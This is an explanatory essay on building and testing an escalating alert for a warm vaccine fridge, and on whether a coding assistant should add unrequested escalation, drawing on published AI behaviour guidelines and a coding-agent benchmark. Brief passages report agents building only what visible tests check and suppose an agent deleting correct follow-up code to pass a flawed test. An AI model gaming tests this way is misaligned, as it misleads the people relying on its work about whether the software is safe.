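Four rules are few enough for a person to check for contradictions. For larger sets, Ouaknine and Worrell prove in *Safety Metric Temporal Logic is Fully Decidable* that an algorithm can always determine whether some behaviour would satisfy all the rules, provided they are written in a part of metric temporal logic that covers time-bounded responses.

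### Eight tests on a simulated clock

A *simulated clock* lets a test move the program's time forward without waiting. The program has to get the time from a single place that the test can replace. If it calls an ordinary "sleep for 300 seconds" command, the test takes five real minutes. If it reads the time from the database, it gets the real time. The test also needs a fake texting service that records each message, accepts replies and can return errors.

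In the tests below, the fridge stays at 9°C and minutes are counted from the first attempt to contact someone. The repaired program checks for overdue alerts every 10 seconds and for waiting messages every 10 seconds, so a correct text can be about 20 seconds late, and the tests allow a delay of 30 seconds.

| Situation | Expected result | Fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers for 5 minutes | The deputy gets one text between 5:00 and 5:30 | Alert-once code |
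| The manager replies at 4:59 | Nobody gets another message for an hour | A countdown that the reply doesn't cancel |
| The manager replies at exactly 5:00 | The manager owns the alert, and the director gets nothing for an hour; the deputy may get one text | A worker that overwrites the reply |
| The program stops at minute 2 and restarts at minute 10 | The deputy gets a text by 10:30, and the director gets nothing before minute 20 | A deadline that exists only in memory |
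| The manager's text and phone call both fail | The deputy gets a text within 2 minutes | Code that logs the error and counts the alert as sent |
| The rota is empty | The security firm gets a call at once and, if it doesn't confirm, another at minute 15 | A chain that skips every level and ends |
| Nobody answers until 08:00 on Monday | The alert stays open, with never more than 46 minutes between messages | A cap on repeats, or automatic closing |
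| The deputy replies at minute 7 and does nothing | Nobody gets a message until minute 67, when the manager gets a text | A chain that ends at the first reply |

The repaired program from earlier should pass all of these except the empty-rota test, which it fails because it uses a fixed list of three people.

The test of a reply at the deadline should pause the worker after it has read the alert, record the manager's reply, and then let the worker continue. Setting both events to 5:00 isn't enough, because the computer may handle them in the same harmless order every time. The test should also try the two simpler orders, reply first and worker first. The deputy gets a text only if the worker finishes first, which is why the table allows for one text.

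The test that lasts until Monday covers 53 hours and 50 minutes, or about 19,400 rounds of the worker, but it shouldn't take long on a simulated clock. It is worth running in full because a chain with nine repeats would appear to work for the first few hours.

The clinic can give the coding assistant these tests but should hold back a few variations, such as one where the manager has 7 minutes to answer instead of 5. Ma and colleagues' experiment showed that agents sometimes build only what the visible tests check. A program that hard-codes the 5-minute limit would pass the visible tests but fail this variation.

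### The test that expects one message

A more common kind of test checks that the program sent a message. This invented example replaces the texting function with a *mock*, a stand-in that records how the program uses it:

```
def test_warm_fridge_sends_text():
    with patch("fridge.sms.send") as send:
        set_temperature(9)
        run_program(minutes=20)
        send.assert_called_once()
```

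The alert-once function passes the test, but a correct program fails because after 20 minutes without a reply it has texted the manager, the deputy and the director. If the test runs for only two minutes, both programs pass. A coding agent that had included the follow-up might remove it to pass the 20-minute test.

A better final line would compare the whole list of messages with the expected one: the manager at minute 0, the deputy at minute 5 and the director at minute 15, give or take 30 seconds.

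Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied how often agents use such stand-ins, analysing more than 1.2 million changes that programmers and agents made to 2,168 software projects in 2025. Of the agents' changes that touched tests, 36 percent added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the other changes that touched tests. One of their examples, from the open-source project MLflow, ends with the same `assert_called_once` check, which may be suitable there.

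The study counted names containing words such as "mock" and "fake", so it doesn't show how many of the tests were poor, and none of its figures are specific to alerting. But Hora and Robbes warn that tests with mocks may be easier to generate and less effective at checking real interactions. They found that agents relied mainly on plain mocks, while other contributors often used fakes as well. A *fake* is a simplified working version of the real component. The fridge tests need one because a plain mock doesn't send an "OK" reply at 4:59 unless somebody programs it to.

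### Why a code review can miss it

The original fridge function sends a text on line 8 and opens a ticket on line 12, which is all the clinic asked for. A reviewer who compares the code with the request won't notice that the follow-up is missing, because the request didn't include it either.

An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly calls this limit the "intent ceiling". Without requirements, a reviewer can judge whether code looks right but not whether it does what it was meant to do. One example is a web service that lets any logged-in user delete another user's data. The code is clean and handles its inputs safely, but nobody wrote down that only administrators may delete things. The writer also had an AI tool build a bus-timing app, which worked perfectly except that it tracked buses going in the wrong direction.

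The essay goes too far when it calls such faults invisible without a specification. Someone who has been on call may ask what happens if the manager is asleep, and the words "vaccine fridge" give any reviewer, human or AI, a strong hint about the code's purpose. The writer also built a tool that derives requirements from code and documents, and so has an interest in the argument. But a reviewer who has to think of the right question will sometimes miss the fault, especially in a dozen lines of tidy code.

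The six questions make the review more reliable. For each one, the reviewer looks for the line of code that answers it. The answer to "What runs at 02:15 if the manager hasn't replied?" is on line 6 of the original function, where the flag blocks any further message. The reviewer can see that this is a problem without knowing anything about escalation chains.

The essay also recommends writing down what the software must never do. The fridge request includes one such rule, "Never close the alert because nobody has answered", which a reviewer can check by searching the code for every place that closes an alert.

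### A drill with real phones

All eight tests use a simulated phone company and clock, so they can't show that the manager's number is right or that the deputy's phone rings at night. The clinic needs a drill to check those things.

Health departments have learned a lot from drills. The CDC recommends that local departments in the US be able to respond to urgent disease reports within 30 minutes at any hour. In *Improving and Enhancing Telephone-based Disease Surveillance Systems in Local Health Departments*, Dausey, Chandra and colleagues (2007) tested 74 departments with 596 calls over three to four months. The directors had agreed to take part, but the callers posed as doctors or nurses with an urgent case.

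Thirty departments had predicted that callers would consistently reach a responsible officer within 30 minutes, and nine of them were right. In 28 of the 74 departments, at least one call never reached an officer. The median wait was 8 minutes and the average was 63, excluding calls that never reached an officer. A single test call would therefore have made many of these departments look better than they were.

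The study is a working paper from almost 20 years ago, but a peer-reviewed article followed, *Measuring the performance of telephone-based disease surveillance systems in local health departments* (Dausey, Chandra and colleagues, 2008). About 38 percent of the eligible departments did not take part, and they may have done worse than those that did.

Calls that a live person answered first were five times as likely to reach an officer within 30 minutes, while a dedicated 24-hour number made no difference. The comparison was not randomised, but it gives the clinic some reason to choose a standing contact where staff answer the phone instead of a recorded menu.

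The clinic could run its drill in two parts:

1. In the daytime, somebody puts a second thermometer in the fridge and moves the program's probe to a glass of water at room temperature. The manager deliberately ignores the text and the phone call, if there is one, and everyone checks that the deputy's phone rings after 5 minutes.
2. On a night that the staff don't know in advance, the program raises an alert for an imaginary second fridge, so the real one stays monitored. The text looks like any other alert. Whoever replies "OK" immediately gets a message saying that it was a drill, before they get in the car.

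State of Connecticut (2021) has a form for a similar drill, with fields for when the calling began and ended, when the first and last people acknowledged, and which communication platforms the organisers used. For the fridge, the most useful figure is the time from the first text to the first acknowledgment. The Arizona Department of Health Services instead aims for at least 90 percent of the staff on its list to respond within an hour, and reported 93 percent in one quarterly drill. That target suits an emergency that needs the whole team, but the clinic needs only one person, who must be on call that night.

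One successful drill is weak evidence that the chain is reliable. If the chain fails on 12 percent of nights, as in the earlier night-time example, a drill would succeed 88 percent of the time. If the clinic runs one drill a month, on independent nights, the chance of seeing at least one failure in ten months is 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 percent.

Between drills, the formula can serve as a monitor. A small program on another computer could read the alert records every minute and phone somebody if any alert is more than two minutes past its deadline. This would catch a fault that the heartbeat can miss, where the alerting program still runs and sends its signal but has stopped escalating one alert. The same records show how long people take to answer real alerts, so the clinic would learn something about its night-time answer rates even in months without a drill.

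## Should a coding assistant add escalation that nobody asked for?

A clinic that knows the six questions from the previous section can answer them in its request. Otherwise it will probably send the original fifteen words, and the coding assistant has to decide how to handle the missing follow-up. It can write only what the clinic asked for, write that and point out the missing follow-up, ask before writing anything, or add an escalation chain by default.

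The best choice depends on the message. The table compares the fridge with a low-stakes request, "Text the facilities manager when the weekly report is ready."

| Policy | Fridge alert | Weekly report |
|---|---|---|
| Write only what the clinic asked for | The manager sleeps through one text, and the vaccine warms all weekend | The manager sees the text later, and no harm follows |
| Write it and name the gap | The clinic can add a second contact before the first failure, if somebody reads the note | The clinic reads one unnecessary sentence |
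| Ask before writing | The clinic names a deputy and a time limit, but has no alarm until it answers | The clinic has to answer a question about a problem it doesn't have |
| Add escalation by default | The deputy gets a text at 02:15, if the assistant picked the right person | The deputy and the director get texts about a report they may never read |

Not every notification should have an escalation chain. People don't reply "OK" to a notice that the report is ready, so adding a chain to it would be absurd. If the report were ready at 17:00 on Friday and the assistant had reused the repaired program, the program would send about 195 texts by 08:00 on Monday, first in quick rounds and then hourly.

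Few people would want escalation for the report, and the words "vaccine fridge" strongly suggest that the other request is urgent. "Text the owner when a payment fails" is harder to judge, because the payment could be a five-dollar subscription or the staff's wages. Asking the user is most useful when the wording leaves the stakes this unclear.

### The case for adding it

An urgent alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. An experienced on-call engineer would know to ask who gets the alert if the manager doesn't respond, but a clinic administrator may never have used a system that waits for an answer. The administrator may not know to add a deputy, but can delete the line if the assistant includes one.

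An unwanted escalation chain is also easier to notice than a missing one. The deputy complains after the first pointless text, but a missing chain can go unnoticed for months because the program works whenever the manager is awake. The clinic may discover the fault only on the night it loses the vaccine. Yao and colleagues' rule might class the missing follow-up as ambiguous, but that would not make the loss any smaller.

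### The case against, and some replies

A coding assistant lacks the information to decide whom the software may wake. A staff list gives the deputy's number, but it may not show whether the deputy has agreed to night calls, whether the clinic would have to pay for them, or whether the director is on leave. Escalation also reveals to the director that the manager didn't answer, and a log of response times can become a record of each employee's performance. Staff could reasonably expect the clinic to discuss escalation with them before it starts.

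Extra recipients can also cause privacy problems. A text about a warm fridge reveals little, but the same design used for abnormal test results could put a patient's details on two more phones.

The assistant could still send a second text to the manager, whom the clinic has already chosen. Doing so needs no new phone number and shares the alert with nobody else. Under the earlier night-time assumptions, it makes the manager noticeably less likely to miss the alert. It takes very little code, but it doesn't help if the manager is abroad with the phone off. Alerting anyone else still requires a decision from the clinic.

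The clinic would also have to maintain the extra code and the services it depends on, and update the list when the deputy leaves. Supporters of adding the chain can answer that a clinic already takes on some upkeep when it relies on a program to protect its vaccine. But an unmaintained escalation chain can be worse than an obvious gap, because the clinic may believe it has a backup when the second number belongs to a former employee.

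More notifications might also teach people to ignore them. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 1,855 IT operations staff and engineers in nine countries, according to Computer Weekly's *Three-quarters of UK IT teams beset by outages due to missing alerts*. Thirteen percent said they deliberately ignored or suppressed alerts, as did 15 percent of the 300 UK respondents. Splunk benefits if companies think their alerting has problems, although Oxford Economics did the fieldwork. The answers are self-reported, and the survey didn't test whether adding notifications makes people ignore more of them.

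Both sides can use the survey. Three-quarters of the UK respondents said missed alerts had led to outages, which is a reason to follow up on unacknowledged alerts. When asked what contributed most to their stress, 54 percent named false alerts and 34 percent named the overall volume. That suggests the clinic should worry more about false alerts from a badly placed sensor than about a second text for a real fault.

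An escalation chain also sends few extra messages when people answer and many more when nobody does. The clinic wants those extra messages if everyone is asleep and the fridge is warm. But if people have stopped answering because most alerts are false, the chain will make the problem worse, and the clinic should fix the false alerts first.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Two leading developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Both set out general principles, so applying them to the fridge takes some interpretation.

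Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude, its AI model. Anthropic wants Claude to consider several things about a request, and three matter most here. A person's *immediate desires* are what they are asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Their *final goals* are the reasons behind the request. *Background desiderata* are standards a response should meet even if the person never mentions them, such as not switching to another programming language.

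In the fridge example, the clinic's immediate desire is a text and a ticket, and its final goal is usable vaccine. Anthropic gives a similar example, in which somebody who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but need not fix them. By analogy, Claude would write the fridge program and tell the clinic that nobody else gets a message if the manager is asleep.

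The constitution seems to favour pointing out the missing follow-up over choosing a second recipient without telling anyone. One could object that the missing follow-up isn't a separate bug. If "text the manager" really means "get somebody to the fridge", then Claude takes the request too literally when it writes a program that texts once, and it should write the follow-up itself. But Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and whom to wake at night is surely the clinic's decision.

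Anthropic's guidance on asking questions is more mixed. Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but Anthropic doesn't want it to ask more questions than necessary during simple tasks. Asking one question about the fridge seems easy to justify, but asking all six before writing any code might not be. Anthropic also objects to Claude doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why, so if Claude considered an escalation chain and dropped it to keep the program short, it would have to say so.

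OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "follows instructions only literally" is of little use in cases its users didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences and to raise them when appropriate.

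Writing alert-once code without comment comes close to the first failure, and silently adding the deputy and the director comes close to the second. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which the model compares job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours. That is acceptable if the model makes its assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. An assistant could meet the same standard by adding the escalation chain openly, with a clear note such as "I assumed the deputy is next, after 5 minutes."

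One example that thezvi quotes is a fairly close parallel. A user asks for chicken pad Thai, and an old email shows that the user has a severe peanut allergy. The good response is to ask whether to add an allergy note to the order. Ordering without mentioning the allergy is bad, and so is adding the note without asking, because the user had given that information to a different restaurant. This privacy concern doesn't fully apply to a staff list that the clinic itself supplied, but it does apply to alerts that contain personal details.

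OpenAI is stricter about actions that go beyond what the user has authorised. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model proposes limits for booking a business trip to London, including a $4,000 budget. It may not exceed those limits even if that would serve the user's interests. Similarly, a clinic that has approved texts to its manager has arguably not approved texts to its director. The comparison is weaker if the assistant only writes the program, because the clinic can read the code before any message goes out.

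OpenAI wants its models to follow relevant professional norms and do work people can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Acknowledgment timeouts are a professional norm in on-call software, so a coding assistant has a reason to at least mention them, even if the user didn't ask.

In a version of the Spec that predates the October revision, OpenAI (2025) told its models to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents filling in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. An assistant can therefore fill in a detail such as a 5-minute timeout, but it should be careful about adding a text to the deputy at 02:15, which is a real-world effect.

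Neither company's document determines what an assistant will do. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of its constitution. thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. Deciding whether to ask about a deputy or merely mention one is probably a difficult case.

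### What coding agents learn by asking

Asking works only if the assistant asks the right question, understands the answer and turns it into working code. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these steps separately, using 100 programming tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Every task began with an incomplete request, and the coding agent could question a simulated client, another AI model that knew the complete requirements.

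After the agent finished asking questions, the researchers made two copies of it, both with the same knowledge. One copy wrote the software, which then had to pass acceptance tests, and the other answered questions about what the client wanted. Each of the 512 *requirement units* in the tasks had its own question and tests, so the researchers could compare what an agent understood with what it built.

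Li and colleagues tested nine models. The share of tasks on which a model passed every test ranged from 39 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash to 67 percent for GPT-6 Astra. For two of the cheaper models, they also varied when the agent got its information.

| Tasks passed, out of 100 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 6 | 5 |
| Questions before coding only | 49 | 39 |
| Questions before and during coding | 26 | 13 |
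| Complete requirements from the start | 75 | 71 |

Asking helped a great deal. When the agents could not ask, they met only 36 to 38 percent of the individual requirements, which suggests that guessing what a client wants is risky. But many of those requirements may have been specific rules or data formats that nobody could have guessed. A rough guess would do for the fridge timeout. Whether the deputy will take night calls is more like the benchmark's requirements, because only the clinic knows.

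The agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they worked. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents may have confused old assumptions with newer answers, but they didn't test this directly. In the fridge example, this result is at least a reason to ask about the deputy before designing the program.

Even the agents that asked first obtained full details of only 33.6 to 53.7 percent of the requirements missing from the initial request, on average, depending on the model. These averages exclude unusually long and short conversations. An assistant could therefore ask several sensible questions about the fridge and still not ask what happens if the manager doesn't reply.

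The agents had less trouble understanding the answers. When the client had fully explained a hidden requirement, the agents later described it wrongly 2.8 to 6.4 percent of the time and incompletely another 2.4 to 14.9 percent.

Agents sometimes explained a requirement correctly but still wrote code that failed it. Across the models, 8.7 to 13.7 percent of correctly explained requirements failed their tests. These failures made up 6.1 to 7.8 percent of the 512 requirements given to each model. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that badly formed data should cause an error and that a valid empty history should not, but its program converted the bad data into a valid empty list and reported no error.

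Li and colleagues don't report how often code failed to meet the requirements that agents uncovered by asking. The closest figures come from runs where the agents had complete requirements from the start. In those runs, GPT-5.6 Luna's code failed to meet 6.8 percent of the requirements and GLM-5.3 Flash's failed to meet 8.9 percent.

Small failure rates add up when a program has several requirements. Suppose the clinic answers all six questions and the assistant has a 90 percent chance of coding each answer correctly. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all six are coded correctly is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Mistakes probably cluster in practice, which would raise that figure, but the clinic would still need to run the tests on a simulated clock.

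The benchmark doesn't measure how often an assistant would ask about the fridge unprompted, because the researchers instructed every agent to clarify missing details. The simulated client was also unusually helpful. A second AI model checked its replies and sent 561 of 4,418 back for revision, and just over half of those had been wrong. A busy clinic administrator has nobody checking their replies and may not have decided who the second contact is. GPT-6 Astra, which got the highest score, also helped construct the tasks and tests, although human reviewers checked them.

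### A blank space for the second contact

For the weekly report, the assistant should write only what the clinic asked for. For the fridge, it should ask one question before it starts: "If the manager doesn't reply, who should get the next text, and after how many minutes?" By asking, the assistant alerts the clinic to the gap and lets people who know the staff choose the next contact.

Sometimes nobody answers the assistant either. The administrator may have sent the request at 17:25 and gone home, and a coding task that waits for a reply until Monday leaves the fridge with no alarm at all. The assistant can then write a provisional version that keeps texting the manager, and leave a visible space for somebody else:

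```
CONTACTS = [
    ("manager", MANAGER, 5),      # minutes to answer
    # Second contact: NOT SET. If the manager is asleep,
    # nobody else will get a message.
]
```

An administrator who doesn't read code won't see that comment, and a note at the end of the assistant's reply is easy to skim past. Like an alert without escalation, the note is sent once, with no check that anyone has read it. A set-up screen that requires either a second number or the word "none" would be more reliable, because somebody has to make the choice.

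The screen should appear only during installation, while a person is at the keyboard. If the program also could not restart without a second contact, an automatic update at 02:12 on Saturday could leave the clinic without even the text to the manager.
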